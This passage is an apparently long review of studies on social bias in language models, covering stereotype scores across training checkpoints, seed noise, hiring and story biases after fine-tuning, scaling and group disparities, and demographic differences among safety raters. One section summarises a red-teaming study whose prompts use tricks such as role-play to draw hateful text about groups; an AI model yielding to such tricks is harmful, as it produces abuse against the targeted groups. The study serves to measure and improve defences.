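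A model that prefers one answer letter gets a falsely reassuring bias score on BBQ. The basic score is twice the stereotyped share of the answers that name a person, minus one. BBQ spreads the stereotyped person, the other person and "can't tell" evenly over the letters, so a model that always picks A chooses each about a third of the time. Half of its answers that name a person are stereotyped, so its score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The two smaller OLMo 2 models kept their letter preferences even after the last training stage, so the problem isn't limited to early checkpoints.

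### When stereotyped preferences appear

The study by Yahia and colleagues is the largest so far. It covers more than 780 checkpoints from models including OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, Pythia trained with 10 random seeds, and models trained on 25 different data recipes. Its main finding is that stereotype scores rise early in pre-training and then change little. For OLMo 2 1B, the steep part of the rise occurs within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training. The published scores suggest that most of the rise comes even earlier. The overall CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% to 54.9% in the first 10,000 steps, so nearly two thirds of its eventual rise came in about 0.5% of the steps.

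These are the scores by category, in per cent:

| Pairs about | Pairs | Untrained | End of pre-training | End of mid-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 508 | 52.6 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Nationality | 216 | 38.4 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
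| Social class and occupation | 190 | 47.4 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| Age | 91 | 34.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Disability | 65 | 52.3 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 70.8 |
| All, including 11 others | 1,677 | 46.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

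Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns language, from which words tend to occur together. The scores rise alongside the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs. This is weak evidence, since any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing items within a single checkpoint. For each item, it measures how much more often the group word (such as "Italy") occurs in the training text within 40 words of the stereotyped word ("lazy") than within 40 words of the alternative ("diligent"). After adjustment for word frequency and sentence length, these associations were unrelated to the untrained model's preferences but predicted the model's preferences from step 2,000 onwards on both tests. This is still a correlation, but the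 timing fits the explanation well.

The overall score stayed flat after pre-training, but scores for some categories changed. Multiplying the scores by the number of pairs shows that OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotype in 1,002 pairs at the end of mid-training and in 1,001 in the final model. Over the same period, the number of stereotyped choices fell by 19 for race and 7 for sexual orientation, and rose by 11 for gender and 10 for nationality. Some of this is probably noise, and the variation among the 24 checkpoints within mid-training gives a rough idea of how much. Race scores at those checkpoints ranged from 57.5% to 62.0%, and no checkpoint after fine-tuning scored above 56.7%. Nationality scores at the mid-training checkpoints never exceeded 56.0%, and every later checkpoint scored higher. The changes for race and nationality therefore look real but small. The gender scores before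 and after fine-tuning overlap. All of the later checkpoints come from a single fine-tuning run, however, and another run might have changed the scores differently.

The choice of starting checkpoint also affects the measured change. Yahia and colleagues compared model weights and found that the developers of OLMo 2 1B did not begin fine-tuning from the base version they released. The released version scores 61.1% on physical appearance, while the actual starting checkpoint scores 68.1%. Comparing the final model with the released version would therefore show a rise of 9.7 points, although fine-tuning and the stages after it added only 2.8.

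### Two pairs out of 65

The disability score rose from 69.2% to 72.3% during preference optimisation. Stereotyped choices went from 45 to 47 out of 65 pairs, which only returned the count to its level before fine-tuning. In the paired test described earlier, a net change of two can't give a p-value below 0.5. The 95% Wilson interval for 47 out of 65 is 60% to 82%.

The same problem affects comparisons of random seeds. A seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. The highest and lowest overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by 3.94 points, and the highest and lowest physical appearance scores by 19.44 points. They conclude that overall scores can hide larger differences within categories. However, the physical appearance category has only 72 pairs, so a difference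 of 19.44 points amounts to 14 pairs.

To see how much spread chance alone could produce, suppose each model settles each pair by tossing a biased coin, with the bias set to the average score p for that category. By the standard-error formula given earlier, the standard deviation across models is then 5.8 points for physical appearance, where p is 57.1%. The expected gap between the lowest and highest of ten such models is about 3.1 standard deviations, or 18 points. The same calculation for other categories gives:

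| Pairs about | Pairs | Range across ten seeds | Range expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 72 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Disability | 65 | 12.3 | 17.1 |
| Age | 91 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Religion | 111 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Gender | 320 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Race | 508 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| All | 1,677 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The contrast between 3.94 and 19.44 is therefore about what one would expect with 1,677 pairs in one category and 72 in the other. Seeds may still have a real effect on physical appearance scores. Treating each pair as a coin toss overstates the noise when models agree on many of the pairs, as they evidently do for religion and gender. If the ten models also agree on most physical appearance pairs, 19 points is more than chance should produce. Checking this would require the results for each pair, because the category totals don't show how often the models agree.

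### Changing the training data

Yahia and colleagues measured stereotyping in 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data recipe. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, but few changes to the training text had consistent effects. Removing Reddit from one corpus moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both bias tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

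Each recipe in this comparison has only one model, so a difference between two recipes includes variation from the random seed. Among the ten Pythia models, the standard deviation of the overall score was 1.21 points. If it is similar here, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points from seeds alone, and any difference under 3.4 points could easily be due to seeds. Most of the reported effects are smaller than that. The strictest version of a filter based on FineWeb-Edu, a classifier for educational text, had a clearly larger effect, lowering the score for one corpus from 59.2% to 52.0%. This is the most extreme of 25 results, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it would be the first result to repeat with new seeds.

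The category scores are again too noisy to use. The age score varied by 24 points across the recipes, or 22 of 91 pairs, but deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a range of about 20 points among 25 models.

### Stopping training early

A model can also change suddenly in the middle of pre-training. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* tracked Pythia 6.9B on sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun referring to one of them. Each sentence comes with a question about the gender of one of the workers and the options "male", "female" and "not specified". The test uses the probability the model gives each option rather than a generated answer, so it also works on models that can't answer reliably. The fairness measure compares how far these probabilities fall short of certainty when the right answer is "male" and when it is "female".

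The model's results for men and women were nearly level until about step 80,000 of 143,000. After that, the model became more accurate and more confident about men, and the gap between the sexes grew from 0.05 to 0.73. The printed formula can't produce a value above 0.5, so the scale of these figures is unclear. Stopping at step 80,000 would have reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 1.7% and made the model 92.5% fairer on this measure.

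There are reasons to be cautious about this apparently favorable trade. Predicting last words is only one ability, and the developer would skip the last 44% of training. The researchers chose the stopping point from the same curve they used to report the gain, so new test items would probably show a smaller gain. They repeated the test five times, but changed only the order of the answer options. Nobody knows whether the curve from a second training run would turn at the same step, or at all. The researchers themselves warn that stopping early could worsen other biases and that it avoids the problem without fixing it.

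The share of stereotyped answers, a simple count, showed no visible turn at step 80,000. It hid the change, as accuracy did in the smaller Pythia-160m. The stereotype score also counts choices, so it could miss a turn too.

### Changes after pre-training

Two studies of what models write and decide did find changes in the later stages of training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) had four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt left the worker's gender open, supervised fine-tuning raised the odds of a female character to 2.31 times the base model's. The odds were 2.77 times the base model's after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For an occupation in which half of the base model's characters are women, the share would rise to 70% after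 fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals for the three odds figures overlap heavily, so only the increase from the base model to the fine-tuned one is well established.

The occupations kept their stereotyped order. Across all the checkpoints, the odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.2 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. The shift toward women can count as more bias or less, depending on the occupation and the standard. It moved engineers closer to an even split and nurses further from it. Compared with the American workforce, the models overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and more so at each stage. There is no obvious cause in the fine-tuning data, which contain 7.7% more female words than male ones but mention most of the occupations mainly with men.

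When the prompt did state the gender, fine-tuning made the stories about men much more varied in content (by 0.99 standard deviations) and those about women only a little more varied (0.27). However, the base model had to continue a text that began "The [occupation] is", while the later checkpoints were told to write a story. Comparisons with the base model therefore mix the effect of training with that of the prompt. Comparisons among the three later checkpoints don't have this problem, but they show smaller changes.

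*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gave the same prompts to the base and finished versions of ten models, asking them to choose which of two applicants to interview. Names signalled race and gender, and graduation dates signalled an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each version made 121,600 choices. The base versions picked older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones, and later training widened the gap by 3.6 points. The reported standard error of 0.2 points treats the ten models as fixed. A standard error based on the spread between models is about 1.1 points, and the 3.6-point increase is still distinguishable from zero. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants. The average shifts for race and gender were smaller and depended largely on a few unusual models.

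For one of the ten, OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, Bone and colleagues also tested the checkpoints in between:

| Effect on the chance of an interview | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicant (points) | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| Female name (points) | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Black-sounding name (points) | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
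| Match between skills and job (coefficient) | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.27 | 2.38 |

The age penalty doubled during supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterward. The increase was far larger than the test's standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 points, though Bone and colleagues caution against inferring much from a single model.

The last row suggests that part of the change isn't specific to age. Base models choose somewhat erratically, and later training makes them respond more strongly to every factor they treat as relevant. Between the base and final versions, the effect of matching skills grew by a factor of 1.83 and the age penalty by 1.82. But the effects of race and gender didn't grow, so a general increase in decisiveness can't be the whole explanation. Either way, the model rejects older applicants more often.

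### Reconciling the two kinds of result

The results conflict most directly on age. OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotype in 55 of the 91 age pairs at the end of mid-training and again after each of the next two stages. In OLMo 3, the first of those two stages doubled the penalty for older applicants.

A stereotype score reflects what a model predicts in ordinary text, which includes claims such as that old people can't learn new things, while the hiring test measures what the model does when given a task. Fine-tuning trains a model on responses to instructions, so it could easily change the hiring result without changing the stereotype score. Yahia and colleagues provide some support for this. They scrambled a model's internal representation of the group word, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, and then restored the representation using values copied from another version of the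 same model. In the finished model, values from before fine-tuning worked almost as well as the model's own values, and the reverse was also true. The associations from pre-training apparently survive the later stages. But the weights of the two OLMo versions are nearly identical, so this test may not detect a subtle change.

The stereotype score may also be too coarse, and its apparent stability is partly a result of counting choices. Yahia and colleagues instead measured the average size of the preference in StereoSet. After mid-training in OLMo 2 1B, it rose by 8% for gender and 14% for professions, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, it fell by 9% for professions, though that interval includes zero.

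Finally, the studies used different models. OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than the two OLMo 3 models and was trained on different data, so the conflict might disappear if all the tests used the same model.

That is the experiment to do. It would take the base, fine-tuned, preference-optimised and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, and a new set of items about older and younger applicants. Each item would come in three forms: as a pair of plain sentences, as the same pair placed inside a reply to a user, and as a hiring decision. The explanations predict different results:

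| Explanation | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| The models differ | The plain-sentence score also rises at fine-tuning |
| Counting choices is too coarse | The average preference between plain sentences grows, but the count stays the same |
| Fine-tuning changes only replies to users | Preferences grow inside replies but not between plain sentences |
| The base model merely chooses more erratically | The age penalty grows no faster than the effect of skills |

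More than one of these could be true. The experiment would need more than the 91 age pairs in CrowS-Pairs. If 10% of pairs switched towards the stereotype at fine-tuning and 5% switched away from it, detecting the change with 80% power would take about 470 pairs. Several fine-tuning runs from the same base model, with different seeds, would show how much the age penalty varies by chance. A further run without the examples that mention age or careers would test whether those examples cause it. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pre-training, and the Allen Institute has published both the base model and the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, so researchers outside the institute could run these experiments.

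## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

Size is one possible reason why the OLMo models gave conflicting results on age. Whether the gap between groups shrinks or grows with size depends first of all on how the developer measures it. Here are invented results for a smaller and a larger model:

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, group A | 20% | 2% |
| Harm rate, group B | 30% | 5% |
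| Difference in harm rates | 10 points | 3 points |
| Ratio of harm rates (B to A) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Ratio of harmless rates (B to A) | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The rate difference between groups A and B is smaller in the larger model. Out of 1,000 answers about each group, the smaller model gives 100 more harmful answers about B than about A, and the larger model gives 30 more. But the rate ratio is higher in the larger model, because harm fell by 90% for A and only 83% for B. If harmless answers are counted instead, the ratio is close to one, which makes the gap look small.

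The difference and the ratio often move in opposite directions like this when harm falls a long way. If A's rate drops from 20% to 2%, the difference shrinks and the ratio grows whenever B ends up between 3% and 12%. Health statisticians see the same pattern in death rates. As a cause of death becomes rarer, differences between groups tend to shrink and ratios tend to grow. NCHS guidelines from 2005 recommend measuring disparities both ways, and counting the adverse outcome when comparing different health indicators. The difference is more useful for deciding where a fix would prevent the most harm, and the ratio is more useful for judging whether each group got a proportionate share of the improvement.

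### Protection against abuse in Qwen, Gemma and Llama

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 43,961 prompts designed to trick a model into writing hateful text about one of 16 groups. The prompts are in English and Portuguese, with 1,996 to 2,000 for each group in each language. A language model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful sentence about the group, a fictional scenario and one of four tricks, such as asking the tested model to play a character. The defence rate is the share of prompts that drew no harmful content, so it equals 100% minus the harm rate.

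In English, Alibaba's Qwen3 resisted 2% of attacks at 1.7 billion parameters and 16% at 32 billion. The standard deviation of this rate across the 13 groups tested in English rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The larger model resisted 31% of the attacks on Black people, but 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities. Brito and colleagues conclude that scaling magnifies bias, because larger models use their extra capacity to protect the groups most prominent in their training data.

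The near-equality in the small model means little, because rates that average 2% have hardly any room to differ. Brito and colleagues call this artificial parity. If every group's defence rate had risen eightfold, in line with the average, the standard deviation would also have risen eightfold, from 0.4 to 3.2 points. It actually rose to 6.2 points, so by this rough calculation the low starting point accounts for about half of the final spread, and the rest needs another explanation.

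Even the 0.4 spread is doubtful. With 2,000 prompts and a rate of 2%, each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points, so chance alone would produce most of the spread. The labels are also imperfect. Brito and colleagues used the majority vote of three AI judges, which matched human verdicts on 91.3% of a sample of English answers. If the judges wrongly marked just 2% of harmful answers as safe, those errors could account for the small model's entire defence rate.

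The 23-point gap in the larger model is far too big to be chance. Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts and found 95% intervals of at most ±2.5 points for each group's distance from the model's average, though they give no interval for the standard deviation. They also report that no group switched between above and below average in 1,000 resamples, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 31% of the English intervals include zero. This inconsistency concerns groups near the average, so it doesn't cast doubt on the 23-point gap.

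The gap between groups can widen even when harm rates fall for every group. The harm rate for people with disabilities fell from about 98% to 92% or 93%, while the rate for Black people fell from about 98% to 69%. The gap grew whether measured as a difference or as a ratio of harm rates.

The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Each group has its own 2,000 hateful sentences, although Brito and colleagues describe the attacks on different groups as identical. One of the sentences about Asian people says only that they are usually short. If larger models learn to recognise blatant hate first, the groups with the most blatant sentences will gain the most, regardless of what the model has learned about the groups themselves. Rewriting each sentence for every group would distinguish between the two explanations.

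Other models in the study also cast doubt on size as the cause:

| Model | Defence rate | Standard deviation across groups | As a share of the defence rate | As a share of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 points | 20% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16% | 6.2 points | 39% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 9.5 points | 40% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 points | 16% | 9% |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the four, resisted the most attacks. Its disparities between groups were also the smallest relative to its defence rate, but they were larger than Qwen3 32B's relative to its harm rate. Brito and colleagues cite this model as proof that large disparities are avoidable. They then used preference optimisation to train it to refuse such attacks, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans, and its defence rate on those unseen prompts rose from 32% to 73%. Later training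 can evidently change a model's protection a great deal without changing its size. However, the study had no harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing too much.

### Conflicting results since 2022

Earlier researchers had found that larger models could look better or worse on the same test. In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) gave older language models pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, "he" or "she". The sentences were about, for example, an engineer and a client, and the model had to work out whom the pronoun meant. The model made a gender error when changing the pronoun changed its answer.

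Larger models made fewer gender errors, but in two of the three model families, gender errors made up a larger share of all errors as size increased. The share rose from 20% to 32% to 41% across the three DeBERTa sizes and from 17% to 22% in RoBERTa, while in T5 it went from 16% to 20% and back to 17%. DeBERTa's larger share could still mean less harm. If the smallest version made 100 errors and the largest made 40, gender errors would have fallen from 20 to about 16 even though their share doubled. But the remaining gender errors became more one-sided, and in the largest DeBERTa all of them followed the stereotype. The shares are reported without uncertainty intervals, and they are least certain for the best models because those make the fewest errors.

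Tal and colleagues also had RoBERTa and T5 fill in the blank in sentences like "___ worked as a nurse". The larger versions linked jobs to the stereotyped gender more strongly. Like the stereotype score, this test measures what a model predicts in ordinary text, whereas the pronoun test measures mistakes on a task with a right answer.

Whether bias grows or shrinks with model size can also depend on the training data. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of BERT, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, on text from across the web, and on a mixture of the two. For each kind of data, all four sizes were trained on the same text for 8,000 steps. The gap between "he" and "she" across 28 occupations grew slightly with size for models trained on Wikipedia, shrank for those trained on web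 text, and showed no clear trend for those trained on the mixture. A plausible reason is that larger models reproduce their data more faithfully. Ali and colleagues found that some occupations, such as professor, occurred with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia than in the web text. However, they trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so random variation could account for a slight trend.

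Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and counted the harmless comments they flagged. Larger models raised fewer false alarms, and the rates varied less between about 50 identity groups, whatever the pre-training data. Comments mentioning gay people remained an outlier at every size. We would expect less variation when all the rates fall, as in the opening example, so the ratios between groups may not have improved.

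*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge et al., 2026) found that smaller models generally showed stronger gender stereotypes. The researchers removed signs of gender from 958 French patient records and asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). The bias score is the root mean squared distance from 4, and is positive if the guesses lean male. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65.

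These scores measure confident guessing more than stereotyping. A model that answered 6 for every patient would score 2 without using occupation or anything else in the record. The larger Llama model may simply be better at following an instruction to express uncertainty. In a separate analysis, Ngo and colleagues tested for stereotypes more directly by checking which facts went with which guesses. Most models tended to guess that manual workers were male and that clerical and service employees were female, and the two Llama models followed much the same pattern. The smaller Llama model may therefore have similar stereotypes to the larger one and express them more confidently.

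### How a group's data affect its results

Larger training runs usually use more data as well as more parameters, and the extra data may help some groups more than others. In 2021, Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for this. If a model trains on n examples, of which n_g come from group g, the group's expected loss, or average prediction error, is roughly

loss_g = a_g n_g^(−p) + b_g n^(−q) + c_g.

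The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and the second shrinks as the total amount of data grows, because some of what the model learns from other groups' examples applies to everyone. The constant c_g is the error that more data of this kind cannot remove. All the constants, including p and q, can differ between groups.

Suppose a_g = 2, b_g = 1 and both exponents are 0.5. Group B has 400 of 10,000 examples and c_B = 0.02, so its loss is 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.13. Adding 1,200 examples from B cuts its loss to about 0.08, while adding 1,200 from group A leaves it near 0.13. Suppose instead that the developer quadruples the data and keeps each group's share fixed. With c_A = 0.005, A's loss falls from 0.035 to 0.020 and B's from 0.13 to 0.075. The difference drops from 0.095 to 0.055, but the ratio of B's loss to A's stays at about 3.7 and approaches c_B / c_A = 4 as the data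 grows. More data in the same proportions would keep shrinking the difference, but the losses would never become equal.

The formula is hard to use for precise predictions. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* found that small changes in the data altered the fitted curves considerably, so it used straight lines instead. The lines were fitted to results from image and text classifiers fine-tuned on datasets of constant size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. According to the slopes of those lines, going from 0% to 100% raised accuracy on the group by 0 to 14 points. For chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned without any older patients did as well on them as one fine-tuned only on older patients. For photographs of skin, leaving out one source of images lowered accuracy on that source by nearly 10 points.

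The difference between the model's internal representations of the groups predicted these results better than three common explanations did. Those explanations, which were not reliable predictors, were that a group was rare in the earlier training data, that the model initially did badly on it, or that it had an unusual mix of right answers. The researchers measured the difference in representations with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε among cases with the same right answer, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is 10 percentage points.

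In two larger medical models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or view raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer could therefore measure the distance before paying to collect more data on a group. The evidence comes from yes-or-no classification with two groups at a time, and it might not apply to text written by a chatbot.

### "Scaling Laws Do Not Scale"

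A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model improves as its parameters, data or computation increase. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that these improvements may not benefit everyone. An evaluation score reflects the people whose data went into it. As datasets grow, they include more communities, some of which want incompatible things from a model, so a single score is more likely to misrepresent somebody. This problem goes beyond a gap in harm rates, because measuring that gap assumes that every group agrees on what counts as harm. If two groups disagree about whether a joke is hateful, the same change to a model can reduce harm by one group's definition and increase it by the other's.

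The argument is conceptual, and its link to training data is its weakest point. The number of communities a model affects depends on who uses it. A small model released worldwide has to serve as many communities as a large one, so the objection applies to any single score for a widely used product.

A stronger reply starts from the analogy that opens Diaz and Madaio's paper. Models trained on many languages can get worse at each of them because the languages compete for a limited number of parameters, and performance tends to drop most for rarer languages. If the same happens with communities, adding parameters should help the rare ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for such an effect in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, though with artificial tasks instead of communities. They proved that in a simple model with room for N features, the best solution keeps the N features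 with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's frequency, so the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A model with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, while a model with room for five learns the rare task's best feature. Small models also forgot the rare task during training. They learned it briefly when they saw an example of it, but common examples then overwrote what they had learned. Huang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters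 by adding new tasks to the training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks.

This addresses the argument's point about capacity but not its point about values. A model that learns more about a small community may also learn stereotypes about it, and adding parameters does not resolve disagreements over what counts as harm.

### What a clean comparison needs

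Models in the same published family rarely differ only in size, and any of the other differences could change how a model treats a group. Brito and colleagues' four Llama models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), and Ngo and colleagues' two also come from different releases. The two Mistral models in the French study have vocabularies of 32,768 and 131,072 tokens. Even the Qwen3 models, which share a release, were post-trained differently. Alibaba put the 32-billion-parameter version through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but trained the small versions mainly on the outputs of larger ones.

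A controlled comparison would train every size of model on the same text in the same order, with the same vocabulary and post-training, and would repeat each size with several random seeds. The Pythia models share their text, its order and their vocabulary, but have no post-training. Researchers could already give Brito and colleagues' prompts to the four K2-Horizon models that differ mainly in size. It would also help to compare the finished smaller model with an earlier checkpoint of the larger one that predicts text equally well. If the gap between population groups differed between those two models, that would point to size itself rather than general skill.

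Two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On others, performance rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. On one test of common sense, one research group got an irregular curve and another got a smooth one. A harm gap combines two such curves, one for each population group, so a developer shouldn't assume that a gap measured in small models will follow the same trend in a large one.

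The choice of measure also affects how many prompts are needed. With the rates in the opening example and separate prompts for each group and model, it takes about 700 prompts per group for each model to have 80% power to show that the difference shrank. It takes about 2,240 to show that the ratio grew, because the ratio depends heavily on the larger model's few harmful answers.

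## Surveys of people who judge harm

Every comparison of harm between checkpoints or model sizes requires someone to decide which answers are harmful. Often the only basis for that decision is people's opinions, so labeling is in effect a survey, and the harm rate depends on who responded as well as on what the model wrote.

The measured rate of harm also depends on how the developer combines people's judgments. The developer can average the share of a population that would call each answer harmful, or count the answers that a majority would call harmful. If 45% of people object to each of 100 answers, the average is 45% and the majority-vote rate is zero. If a slightly stricter pool replaces them and 55% object to each answer, the average rises by 10 percentage points and the majority-vote rate rises to 100%.

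### 252 raters and 1,340 conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, measured how much such judgments vary between groups. They had 252 raters in the United States and India judge a chatbot's last reply in 1,340 conversations where people had tried to provoke it into unsafe replies. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters, for a total of 101,286 rater-conversation pairs. The researchers recruited raters in three rounds, stratifying the first two by gender and country and the third, which was all American, by gender, ethnicity and age. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about each conversation, and a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater if they answered "unsafe" to any of them.

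In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Nine of 25 White raters (36%) and 16 of 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe. The 95% interval for the gap is about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so a typical gap is probably smaller.

The paper analyses all the ratings with Bayesian multilevel models, which estimate how strict each rater is in general and how unsafe each conversation seems to raters overall. The simpler model adds ethnicity, gender, age, education and recruitment round. On that model's scale, where 1 means no difference, South Asian raters were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe (3.08, 95% interval 2.17 to 4.39), and East Asian raters were less likely (0.53, 0.36 to 0.77). Older raters were less likely than younger ones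 to do so (0.67, 0.61 to 0.74). The paper calls these figures odds ratios, but they come from a probit model, which does not work in odds, so true odds ratios would lie further from 1.

The intersectional models let the effects of the other characteristics differ by ethnicity. These are the main interactions, each relative to White raters:

| Interaction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian and woman | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
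| South Asian and woman | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |
| Indigenous and severity of harm | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.53 |
| South Asian and severity of harm | 1.09 | 0.96 to 1.24 |
| Black and severity of harm | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.12 |
| Indigenous and no education beyond high school | 3.12 | 0.79 to 15.71 |

White women were, if anything, stricter raters than White men, while East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men. The interval for South Asian women includes 1, although the paper lists their result among its strong effects.

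Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other characteristics, but their simpler model shows clear overall differences for South Asian and East Asian raters. Those differences are hard to see in the intersectional model because its figure for each ethnicity describes only a reference category, such as men. None of the models includes country, so the South Asian figure may partly reflect a difference between India and the United States.

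### Ten raters and 3,500 ratings

Only 10 of the raters identified as Indigenous. If each rated 350 conversations, they supplied about 3,500 ratings, which sounds like plenty. But a strict person is strict about many conversations, so one person's ratings are clustered like prompts from one template. By the same calculation, the effective sample size for k raters who each give m ratings with a correlation of ρ is

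km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 3,500/70.8, or about 49 independent ratings. If 40% of the 3,500 ratings were "unsafe", the 95% interval would extend about 14 points either way, compared with 1.6 points if all the ratings were treated as independent. Longer sessions hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed k/ρ, which is 50 here. If the same ten people rated only 100 conversations each, the effective size would already be about 48. The variances that Homan and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.28 in the underlying tendency to call things unsafe, which would lower the ceiling to 36.

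Their models allow for this clustering, so the intervals in the table already include it. The education result is too uncertain to use, since it compares a few Indigenous raters with a few others and its interval runs from below 1 to almost 16. The severity result is better supported. From benign to extreme conversations, the estimated chance that an Indigenous woman would say "unsafe" rose from 20% to 53%, while for White women it rose by 11 points. (This effect is 1.97 times in the paper's text but 1.25 in its table.) However, the researchers compared seven ethnic groups with White raters on severity. Even if no group differed, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of seven independent intervals would exclude 1. The Indigenous category also combines Native Americans, Mexican Indigenous people, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and ten paid contractors can't represent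 all of them. The finding is a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but it can't yet be generalized to Indigenous people.

Ignoring the clustering also makes differences between AI models look too certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a model that matched human raters and a copy with 30% of its responses altered at random. They resampled real ratings from DICES, the public dataset that contains the conversations Homan and colleagues used. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when the same raters judged every conversation. For social media comments rated in batches, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

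A developer comparing two checkpoints can remove much of this noise by giving every rater answers from both, in random order and without saying which checkpoint produced each answer. A strict rater then raises both harm rates, so the difference between them changes much less.

### Whether group differences replicate

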